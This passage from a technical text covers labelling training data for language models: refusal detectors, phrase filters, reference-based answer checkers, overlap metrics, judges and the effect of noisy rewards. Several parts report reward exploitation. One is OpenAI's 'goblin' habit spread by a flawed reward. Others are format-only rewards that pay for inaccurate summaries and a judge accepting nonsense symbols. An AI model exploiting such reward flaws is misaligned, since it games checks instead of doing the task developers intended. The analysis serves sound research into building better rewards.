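A longer list would catch some of the missed refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that, of the refusals a detector of opening phrases missed, 37% were deflections, 26% pushed back against the request, and 25% used refusal phrases that weren't on the list. Those phrases are the easiest to add. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 answered one of Li and colleagues' requests with "I'm not going to help with this", which matches none of the openings in *No for Some, Yes for Others*. But a developer would have to update the list for each new model, and even closely related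 models can word their refusals differently. Qwen3-8B apologised in 14% of its refusals, and the larger Qwen3-32B in 61%.

Speed is a weak reason to accept these errors when filtering a fine-tuning set. Xie and colleagues' fine-tuned Mistral model judged 440 responses in about 11 seconds, a rate of a million in about seven hours. GPT-4o took about 260 seconds to judge the same 440 responses, and its agreement with human labels was slightly lower. Fine-tuning the Mistral model did require human labels, and Xie and colleagues used 2,640.

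Even a good judge can't settle every case, because people disagree about what counts as a refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* compared the majority verdict of three automatic judges with that of three people on 50 responses. The two majorities agreed on 45, and the people had split two to one on each of the other five.

### Style and slant in synthetic data

When a developer uses one model to write training data for another, the new model can pick up the first one's habits. A statement about when the first model's knowledge ends, for instance, is probably wrong for the new one. *Olmo 3* used rules to remove outputs that mentioned date cutoffs, contained excessive repetition or included Chinese characters. Each filter removed no more than 1% of the data.

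If a stock phrase is separate from the answer, as a closing offer of further help often is, a developer could delete only that part of the output. The Olmo 3 developers cleaned web pages this way, deleting lines that contained boilerplate such as "items in cart" and keeping the rest of the page unless too little was left.

Some stock phrases are bad only because the model overuses them. "I'm sorry" is a good reply to someone whose dog has died, so deleting every output that contains it would remove useful examples. The developer can instead limit its share of the data. If M outputs lack the phrase and the developer wants a share t of the final set to contain it, the number to keep is

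k = tM / (1 − t)

Suppose 8,000 of 100,000 outputs contain the phrase and the target is 2%. The number of those outputs to keep is then k = 0.02 × 92,000 / 0.98, or about 1,878. Choosing them at random preserves the mixture of good and bad uses, while choosing them by quality requires a person or a model to read the outputs.

Phrase filters can also target political slant. In internal audits, NVIDIA found that some of the models generating data for Nemotron 3 Nano occasionally produced text that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It removed every output that matched patterns such as "our nation/party [...]" and "our values". The word "our" is a reasonable sign of slant, because a neutral account of a country's politics would normally say "the party". But the patterns would also match a campaign speech that a user had asked for or a company's statement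 of "our values", and they would miss an equally slanted answer written in the third person.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* doesn't report how many outputs this filter removed or how many of those were acceptable. The final training mixture had more than 18 million samples, so even a low rate of false positives could have removed many acceptable ones. NVIDIA's published tests cover subjects such as mathematics, coding, tool use and long documents. They don't measure political slant, so there is no evidence on whether the filter made the model more neutral.

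Patterns are more reliable when the fault has a fixed format. NVIDIA also wanted to stop its model from calling tools, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, when none were available. A program can recognise a tool call because the call must follow a set format to run. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 2,000 mathematics and science problems, and NVIDIA turned them into about 50,000 preference examples for DPO. If the prompt offered no tools, an output that tried to call one could be the dispreferred output in a pair.

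After 50 training steps, the share of answers with an unwanted tool call fell from 8.33% to 0.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 1.25% to zero on a 2025 mathematics competition. Accuracy also rose by about four percentage points on both tests, but many of the pairs rewarded correct answers, so the tool-call rule may have contributed little to the gain. NVIDIA left this step out of the released model because reinforcement learning had achieved similar results.

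### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which single words helped to expose a faulty reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few references to "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

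The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where the words were appearing. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions as responses without it. The instructions explained some of this, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next.

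OpenAI suspected that training was the cause, so it used its coding agent, Codex, to examine outputs that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the rewards for outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs that didn't. One reward stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to outputs with either word. OpenAI had designed that reward to encourage the Nerdy personality, not to look for particular words.

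Outputs should be compared within the same task, because a request for a fantasy story will produce more goblins than a request for tax advice, and the two may receive different rewards for unrelated reasons. Even then, the comparison doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the scores, since outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. To test that, a developer could replace "goblin" with a neutral word in each output and score it again. The 76.2% also doesn't measure how large the difference in scores was, but even a small difference can affect training. If two outputs with "goblin" receive 0.82 each and two without it receive 0.80 each, DeepSeek's method of comparing outputs would convert those rewards to +1 and −1.

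The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of the creatures rose in Nerdy outputs during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs produced without those instructions. OpenAI thinks that reusing outputs as training data made this worse. The reward favoured playful outputs, some of which mentioned goblins, and the model began to mention goblins more often. When such outputs went into fine-tuning data, the model learned the habit again by imitating them.

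A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered out training data that contained them. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples it removed or give the filter's error rate. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to talk about creatures unless the subject was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted by PC Gamer.

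### Words as a condition for reward

Some prompts tell the model which words to use, such as by asking it to mention a product by name, avoid a technical term, or use a word exactly three times. A program can check such an instruction by counting matches, and the developer can use the result as a reward. The check covers only that part of the request. For the prompt "Explain why bread rises. Use the word 'yeast' and avoid the word 'gas'", a program that matches whole words, ignoring capitalisation, can check whether the response follows the two word instructions but not whether it explains why bread rises.

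| Output | A careful reader | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast feeds on sugar and releases bubbles that stretch the dough. | desirable | passes |
| Bread rises because yeast makes it rise. | undesirable | passes |
| Yeast releases carbon dioxide, a gas that stretches the dough. | undesirable | fails |
| Yeasts feed on sugar and release bubbles that stretch the dough. | desirable | fails |

The second output passes the check without explaining anything. The last one fails because the program doesn't count "yeasts" as "yeast". If the prompt contained only the instruction to avoid "gas", a refusal or an empty output would pass too.

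When NVIDIA prepared fine-tuning data for Nemotron 3 Nano, it took instructions from IFEval and IFBench, two collections that come with programs for checking compliance. It had language models play users who gave these instructions over one or more turns, and kept a conversation only if every turn passed the relevant checks. A language model judge then removed answers that followed the instructions only trivially or superficially. NVIDIA's use of a judge suggests that some answers passed the checks but weren't good enough to train on, though NVIDIA doesn't say how many.

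For reinforcement learning, NVIDIA created 46,000 IFEval-style tasks. Another 3,000 tasks used a language model to judge subtler instructions in longer conversations. A third set of 9,000 tasks asked the model being trained to summarise a document in a specified data format. It earned a reward only if its output matched the format exactly. For simplicity, NVIDIA did not reward the content, so an inaccurate summary could earn as much as an accurate one.

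NVIDIA trained on these tasks together with others in mathematics, coding, science and tool use. It found that training on one kind of task alone often caused lasting drops in performance on other tests. The other tasks in the mixture also reward accuracy, though they don't correct the reward given to a bad summary.

The finished model did much better on instructions that a program can check than on subtler ones. It scored 71.5% on IFBench, compared with 51.0% for a similarly sized Qwen3 model. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model follows instructions through a long conversation, it scored 38.5%, compared with 44.8% for Qwen3. Since the two models differ in many other ways, this is only a hint that skill at following checkable instructions may not carry over to instructions in general.

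Phrases can also define the main behaviour that a developer wants. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, trained models to refuse questions about a chosen subject, such as the novelist Stephen King, while still answering similar questions about other people. To make the second kind of question, they had GPT-4o mini replace King with someone like J.K. Rowling. The reward for an output was

r = α·R + (1 − α)·K for questions about King

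r = β·(1 − R) + (1 − β)·G for the similar questions

R is 1 if the output matches a list of refusal patterns and 0 otherwise. K is 1 if the output names King, and G is 1 if the output is similar enough to the original model's answer. The weights α and β are between 0 and 1. A model that refused everything would do well on the first line and badly on the second.

Before this training, the model almost never refused such questions, so nearly all its outputs would have received the same low reward and given it nothing to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore began by fine-tuning it on written refusals. This probably also made the phrase matching more accurate, since the model had learned to refuse in a particular form. They report that the matching agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time, higher than in any of the comparisons on ordinary refusals.

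The response "I'm sorry, I can't discuss Stephen King, who wrote *The Shining*" could still earn the full reward on the first line, although it reveals a fact the model was supposed to withhold. Zhang and colleagues tested for such leaks separately by asking questions about the forbidden subject, and had an automatic judge score the answers for readability, helpfulness and truthfulness. Their method improved on earlier ones by up to 17.5% in withholding the subject and up to 16.3% in the naturalness of the answers.

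## Labelling model outputs by comparison with a reference

A phrase list can identify refusals and verbal tics, but a rule that labels answers as right or wrong needs something to compare them with. Web pages can be compared with a whole body of text, as in the perplexity rule for adult pages. For model outputs, developers usually have one reference answer per prompt, and their methods differ mainly in how far an output can depart from that answer and still be labelled desirable.

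### Exact matching

In the strictest method, a program extracts the final answer from the output, normalises it, and tests whether it equals the reference. To make extraction possible, developers tell the model to put its answer in a fixed place, such as in a box or after the words "Final answer". Normalising removes differences that don't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces, dollar signs and alternative commands for typesetting a fraction.

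Suppose the question is "What is the probability that a fair coin lands heads?" and the reference is "0.5". The answers "0.5", "1/2" and "50%" are right, and "0.005" is wrong. Whether a checker labels all four correctly depends on how it treats the percent sign.

| Rule | 0.5 | 1/2 | 50% | 0.005 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the characters | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Delete "%", then compare values | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
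| The same, but also accept 100 times or 1/100 of the reference | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Read "%" as "divided by 100", then compare values | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The second rule turns "50%" into "50", which is not equal to 0.5. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* shows a real checker that deletes the percent sign. The third rule fixes that mistake but introduces another. Math-Verify, a checker from Hugging Face, treats percentages as a special case, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

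A checker can fail to extract the answer from a model's output before it compares anything. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 models to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. On mathematics questions, Llama 3 70B broke the format more than 60% of the time, which alone lowered its measured accuracy by 29 points. Checker faults also distort public rankings. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes re-scoring all 3,751 models on the leaderboard because its mathematics test was broken.

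### How often answer checkers are wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers from a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers were right, and its labels closely matched people's on a sample. At least 98% of the answers each checker accepted were right. The table shows the share of right answers that each checker accepted.

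| Checker | Average of four mathematics sets | Skywork-OR1 (the hardest for all three) | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 93% | 88% | 47% |

Huang and colleagues' main figure of 86% is therefore the average for the simplest checker. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. Science answers are even harder to check, because they can differ in units or contain ordinary words. Math-Verify also accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, which can solve questions with more complicated answers.

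In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked only at rejected answers. They had a seven-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and collected 226,000 answers that a checker called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were right. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and found one wrong answer. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

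The 38.5% figure is compatible with Huang and colleagues' results, although it looks far worse, because the share of rejected answers that are right rises as the model improves. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the checker accepts 93% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. It rejects 63 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so 39% of the rejected answers are right. If the model gets only 500 questions right, the same checker rejects 35 right answers and 500 wrong ones, and the share drops to 7%.

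In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested checkers without a judge by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection was therefore a mistake. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the four were settings of Math-Verify, which accepted 53.8% and 79.9%. With the default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a few lines of code could prevent most of these. Real outputs don't contain these variations in the same proportions, so the figures don't estimate how often a checker errs in training.

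One of the four configurations also accepted wrong answers. To allow for rounding, it treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than about 0.01%. That tolerance rejects 5,001 when the reference is 5,000, but when the reference was 10,000 or more, the checker accepted every answer it could parse that was off by one. Requiring whole numbers to match exactly would fix this.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language models used as checkers tend to accept wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule wrongly rejected 10.4% and wrongly accepted none, while a language model wrongly rejected 16.2% and wrongly accepted 33.6%. Neither kind of checker can correct for a faulty reference, and the survey reports errors in 11% of the reference solutions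 in HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems.

Since a rule's acceptances are so reliable, a developer can have a language model re-examine only the rejections. If the rule accepts a share a₁ of the right answers, and the model accepts a share a₂ of the right answers that the rule rejected, together they accept

a₁ + (1 − a₁) × a₂

On one of Huang and colleagues' mathematics sets, the rule-based checker Math-Verify accepted 93.5% of the right answers, and a small language model recovered half of the rest, bringing the total to about 97%. Training a seven-billion-parameter model with both checkers took 25.7% longer than with Math-Verify alone and raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3%.

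Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to check answers against a reference, and using it added only 6% to the resources needed for training. Accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7% on questions they had selected because the answers are hard to check. On three ordinary tests, accuracy changed by about one point, and it fell on one of them. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify. When answers are plain numbers, a well-configured rule does nearly as well.

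### Word overlap

Exact matching is little use for a reference that is a sentence or a page long. A common alternative is to measure how many words the two texts share. ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers developed for judging summaries, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If L is the length of that sequence, then

P = L / number of words in the output

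R = L / number of words in the reference

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

Take the reference "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius", which has six words.

| Output | A careful reader | L | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils at 90 degrees Celsius. | wrong | 5 | 0.83 |
| The boiling point is 100 °C. | right | 1 | 0.17 |

The false answer scores five times as high as the true one, because the measure gives "90" no more weight than "at". Any cut-off that accepts the true answer therefore also accepts the false one.

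ROUGE-L also gives full sentences low scores when the reference is a short phrase. If the reference is "Paris" and the output is "The treaty was signed in Paris", P is 1/6, R is 1, and the score is 0.29. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used ROUGE-L to label outputs on four reading tests, and the resulting labels matched their correctness labels 73.0% of the time. Gemma 3 27B almost always followed the required format, but ROUGE-L labelling still underestimated its accuracy by 28.7 points, often because its answers were wordy.

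### Why word overlap can still work as a reward

BLEU, a similar measure from machine translation, counts matching runs of one to four words. In its usual form,

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word runs, and so on. Repeating a phrase more often than the reference does earns nothing extra. B is 1 if the output is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output, so very short outputs score badly.

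In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested BLEU on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers from which users had chosen the better one. With references from five language models, BLEU matched the users' choice 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched it 65.1% of the time, and a reward model with eight billion parameters, trained on human preferences, matched it 76.7% of the time.

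They then used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning. The 5,000 training prompts were mostly writing tasks, and the starting model's outputs for them had very low BLEU scores. The table gives the average score on four instruction-following tests, judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
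| BLEU as the reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU worked almost as well as training with the reward model on both Qwen models and slightly better on Llama, and BLEU scored outputs up to 48 times as fast. Random rewards gave almost no improvement on the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains came from BLEU. Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of outputs without knowing which model had written them. The first judged the BLEU-trained model's output at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the second in 52.5%. The second researcher therefore preferred the other model's output almost half the time.

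This can work even though BLEU, like ROUGE-L, can favour a false near-copy over a true paraphrase, because such near-copies are probably rare in practice. The model doesn't see the reference while it is writing, so it can't copy the sentence and change one number. Its outputs for a prompt differ in many ways at once, and a poor one is likely to ignore part of the request, ramble, or use the wrong language or format, all of which reduce its overlap with a good reference. Correct facts can also raise the overlap. Asked for the world's population in 2000 in two languages, one model wrote "6.1 billion" under the right headings and scored 0.18, while another gave a wrong figure and scored 0.10.

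Reinforcement learning also needs only a ranking that is right more often than not. Using different synonyms from the reference lowers the scores of good and bad outputs alike, and much of this noise cancels out over thousands of prompts. The noise doesn't cancel out when a single symbol decides whether an answer is right and the same result can be written in many ways. BLEU scores matched users' judgements poorly on mathematics and reasoning questions.

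### Similarity of embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a word or text, so that texts with similar uses get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. BERTScore, a well-known measure that uses cosine similarity, pairs each word in each text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities for each text. It can match "physician" with "doctor", which word overlap can't.

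Similarity scores can miss negation. Suppose the reference is "The mushroom is safe to eat" and the output is "The mushroom is not safe to eat". If each of the six reference words has a similarity of 0.95 to its match in the output, and "not" has a similarity of 0.5 to its nearest match, the average is 0.95 for the reference words and 0.89 for the output words, giving a combined score of 0.92. A correct paraphrase whose words have an average similarity of 0.8 to their matches would score lower than this contradiction. Comparing one embedding per text often has the same problem, because both sentences are about whether a mushroom is edible.

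A similarity score also needs a cut-off before it can serve as a label, and a badly chosen cut-off can make most of the labels wrong. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested BLEURT, a neural measure of similarity, with a cut-off of 0.5. It labelled 18.4% of answers correctly on a set of easy arithmetic problems and 80.0% on a very difficult mathematics competition. The higher accuracy on the harder test suggests that it was rejecting nearly everything, since most answers to the competition problems were wrong. Using scores only to rank outputs for the same prompt avoids the need for a cut-off.

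### Judges that see the reference

A language model that reads both the output and the reference can detect a "not" or a changed number. Its task is also easier than judging without a reference, because the reference supplies the answer.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues wanted such a judge to need little compute. They took a model with 210 million parameters that processes text in both directions, and trained it on about a million sets of question, answer and reference. It outputs only a probability that the answer is right. A much larger model supplied the training labels, which agreed with human labels 97.5% of the time on a sample. The researchers compared their judge with a rule that extracted the answer by pattern matching (a regular expression) and then applied a task-specific test.

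| Task | Test applied by the rule | Rule's accuracy | Small judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | exact match | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Answers from a passage | ROUGE-L | 73.0% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | Math-Verify | 87.3% | 93.9% |

The small judge did about as well as general models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on most tests, and took about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor. The comparison may favour the small judge because it was trained on the large model's labels, which also served as the correct answers.

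Using the judge only when extraction failed recovered little of the gain. Accuracy on answers from a passage rose only from 73.0% to 75.2%, because most of the rule's errors came after it had extracted an answer. In Huang and colleagues' arrangement, a model re-examines every rejection, so it can also catch those errors.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested their small judge for evaluation but did not use it as a reward. A judge that sets rewards also has to resist outputs that exploit its weaknesses. Huang and colleagues gave several judges nonsense answers. One judge, which they had fine-tuned to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, accepted meaningless symbols such as "{" 29.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for another that gives its verdict directly. The small judge also gives its verdict directly, which may help it resist such outputs, but this would need to be tested.

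For open-ended requests, no single answer is right, so the judge has to decide which of two outputs is better. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models make such choices on five datasets with human labels. GPT-4o wrote references for most of the prompts. The judges saw each pair in both orders, to offset any preference for the first or second position.

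| What the judge receives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The researchers' instructions, no reference | 73.7% |
| A reference, with earlier researchers' instructions | 74.0% to 74.8% |
| A reference, and an instruction to pick the more similar output | 77.7% |
| A reference, and detailed instructions for using it | 79.1% |

The detailed instructions told the judge to check facts against the reference, mark down material that went beyond it, and consider how closely each output matched the reference's quality. Weak judges improved the most. Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1% with a basic prompt to 77.5% with the detailed instructions and a reference, but better instructions without a reference had already raised it to 72.3%.

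Shi and colleagues then used references in training. They had DeepSeek-V3 generate references for 60,000 instructions, which cost about $40, and trained two models to imitate them. Each model then generated five outputs per instruction and compared every pair of its own outputs, using the reference as a guide. The best and worst outputs became the preferred and dispreferred outputs in a DPO pair. For comparison, the researchers also chose pairs in other ways. The scores below come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model compares the outputs with GPT-4's.

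| How they chose the pairs | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs, imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Own judgement, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Own judgement with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
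| Separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Seeing the reference helped in all four columns, although the 2.3-point gain in the last is within the margin of error. The models did about as well as they did with a reward model that other researchers had trained on preference data. ROUGE improved every score but did much less well than the judges on AlpacaEval, which limits what can be concluded from the *BLEUBERI* result. Chang and colleagues started from models that often failed to follow instructions, whereas these models had already learned to imitate the references. Their outputs probably resembled the references in format and vocabulary, so there were fewer differences for word overlap to detect.

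The quality of the references mattered too. With references from the weaker GPT-4o mini, the Llama model reached only 44.4 on AlpacaEval, though it still did better than when no reference was shown.

### Treating every reference as good and every output as bad

The methods so far compare each output with the reference before labelling it. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the comparison. It labels every reference text desirable and every output of the current model undesirable. Each round has three steps:

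1. The model writes an output for each prompt that has a reference.
2. Each reference becomes the preferred text in a pair, and the model's output becomes the dispreferred one.
3. The model trains on the pairs with a loss of the same form as DPO's, using a frozen copy of itself from the start of the round. The improved model then writes the outputs for the next round.

Labelling outputs by comparison with a reference requires no judge, preference data or list of faults. Early in training, the labels are mostly right because a weak model's outputs are worse than good references. The labels become less accurate as the model improves, and many are wrong once its outputs are as good as the references.

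If an output is identical to its reference, the two sides of the loss cancel and the pair has no effect. If the output is different but equally good, training still pushes the model away from it. Whether this changes the model overall depends on how often other pairs push it the other way. Suppose answers to a type of question can be short or long, both are equally good, and 80% of the references are short.

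| Share of the model's outputs that are short | Pairs that favour short answers | Pairs that favour long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% |
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% |

In the remaining pairs, both texts have the same length. At first the model learns to write short answers more often, although they are no better. Once its outputs match the references, the opposing updates cancel out on average and the model stops changing. In theory, then, SPIN ends with a model that writes like the references, and the wrong labels do no net harm at that point.

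Pairs that label the reference desirable and the model's output undesirable do harm if the model is better than its references. Suppose 10% of references and 5% of outputs contain an error, independently of each other. A correct reference is paired with a faulty output in 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of cases, and a faulty reference with a correct output in 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5%. Training would therefore teach the model to make more errors. The developer has to stop before the model overtakes its references or find better ones. Shi and colleagues' method depends less on the quality of the references, because both texts in each pair come from the model and the judge uses the reference only to choose between them.

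### One reference or several

A single reference is enough when a question has one right answer and the method can recognise that answer written in other forms. "What is 3/4 of 12?" needs only "9". "Name a prime factor of 30" has three right answers, so an exact-match rule needs 2, 3 and 5 as separate references. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) lists problems with multiple answers among the cases that Math-Verify may get wrong.

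Word overlap works better with several references when a good answer can be phrased in different ways. In the earlier example, adding "The boiling point is 100 °C" as a second reference and taking the higher score would raise the correct paraphrase from 0.17 to 1. The false answer would still score 0.83, so extra references help identify good outputs but not bad ones.

For BLEU, the quality of the references mattered more than their number. A single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave just over 72% agreement with users, and five references gave 74.2%. A single reference from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer. The length of the references also mattered. Those from Gemini 2.5 Pro were about 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, and they gave only 69.5% agreement.

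A judge that can recognise paraphrases often needs only one reference, if its instructions don't treat every difference from it as a fault. Shi and colleagues' instructions discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which suits factual questions better than requests for poems. SPIN can also use one reference per prompt, but it needs many similar prompts whose references vary as much as good answers do. If every reference is short, the model will learn to avoid long answers, even good ones.

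## What a model learns from wrong labels

Answer checkers reject many right answers, yet models trained with them still improve. Other labelling rules make fewer mistakes at the start of training but ruin the model. The outcome depends largely on whether the model can change its outputs in ways that get them mislabelled.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random error from systematic error. With random error, all bad outputs have the same chance of being mislabelled, and so do all good ones. With systematic error, whether an output is mislabelled depends on something in the question or the output, such as a particular word.

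### Random error weakens the reward

Suppose a rule gives each output a reward of 1 or 0. It rewards a bad output with probability a, and withholds the reward from a good one with probability b. A bad output then earns a on average, and a good one earns 1 − b. If z is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, a single formula covers both:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b)z

The expression equals a when z is 0 and 1 − b when z is 1. The factor 1 − a − b is the gap between good and bad outputs, which statisticians call Youden's index.

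If a rule wrongly rewards 5% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 30% of good ones, a good output earns 0.70 on average and a bad one earns 0.05. The gap is 0.65, compared with 1 for a perfect rule. When one good output is compared with one bad one, the good output gets the higher reward 66.5% of the time, the two tie 32% of the time, and the bad output gets the higher reward 1.5% of the time. Training still pushes the model toward good outputs, but more weakly than a perfect rule would.

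Good outputs receive more reward on average than bad ones as long as a + b is below 1. At exactly 1, both receive the same average reward, so the reward carries no information about which outputs are good. Above 1, bad outputs receive more. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems and randomly flipping the test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

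| Bad outputs rewarded (a) | Good outputs rejected (b) | 1 − a − b | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The third and fourth rows have the same gap, but wrongly rewarding bad outputs did more harm, probably because most of the model's early outputs were bad. Out of 1,000 early outputs, about 128 would be correct. A rule that rejects 70% of the correct outputs and all of the wrong ones gives 38 rewards, all to correct outputs. A rule that accepts every correct output and 70% of the wrong ones gives 738 rewards, only 17% of them to correct outputs.

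*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) used much lower error rates and also found that accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% on six mathematics tests after training with error-free rewards. Wrongly rejecting 10% of right answers reduced that average to 47.8%, and wrongly accepting 10% of wrong answers reduced it to 46.8%.

According to Rad and colleagues' theory, random error with a positive gap slows learning but does not change the final model. Their runs stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to check this. The theory gives a different result when training penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, as is common. Random error then makes the final model worse, because it weakens the reward while the penalty stays the same.

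### How much random error a model tolerates

Some models have learned from very inaccurate rewards. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on the mathematics test MATH-500, even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped. With clean rewards it reached 75.85%. The formula gives a gap of only 0.2 when 40% of rewards are flipped, and a gap of zero at 50%, where the model learned nothing.

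The formula is less successful with other models. Gupta and Joshi point out in their survey that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though the gap was still 0.4. They also found that 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model. This matters because some Qwen models improve on MATH-500 for reasons unrelated to the labels. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems, because it could complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of each one, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%.

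The way errors cluster also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on Python problems with several outputs per problem, and flipped test results in different patterns. When they flipped all the results for a whole group of outputs, average performance stayed within one percentage point of training without errors at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. These estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

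Flipping individual outputs or tests did more damage. At an error rate of 10%, the best score of Qwen3 8B fell from 0.900 to 0.864 and 0.854 respectively, though each of those figures comes from only two runs.

In a group of eight correct outputs, flipping every label gives all eight a reward of 0. Training compares outputs within the group, so they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. Flipping only one label gives that output a score of −2.65 and the others +0.38, so training strongly discourages a correct output. If 10% of labels were flipped independently, 57% of such groups would contain at least one flipped label.

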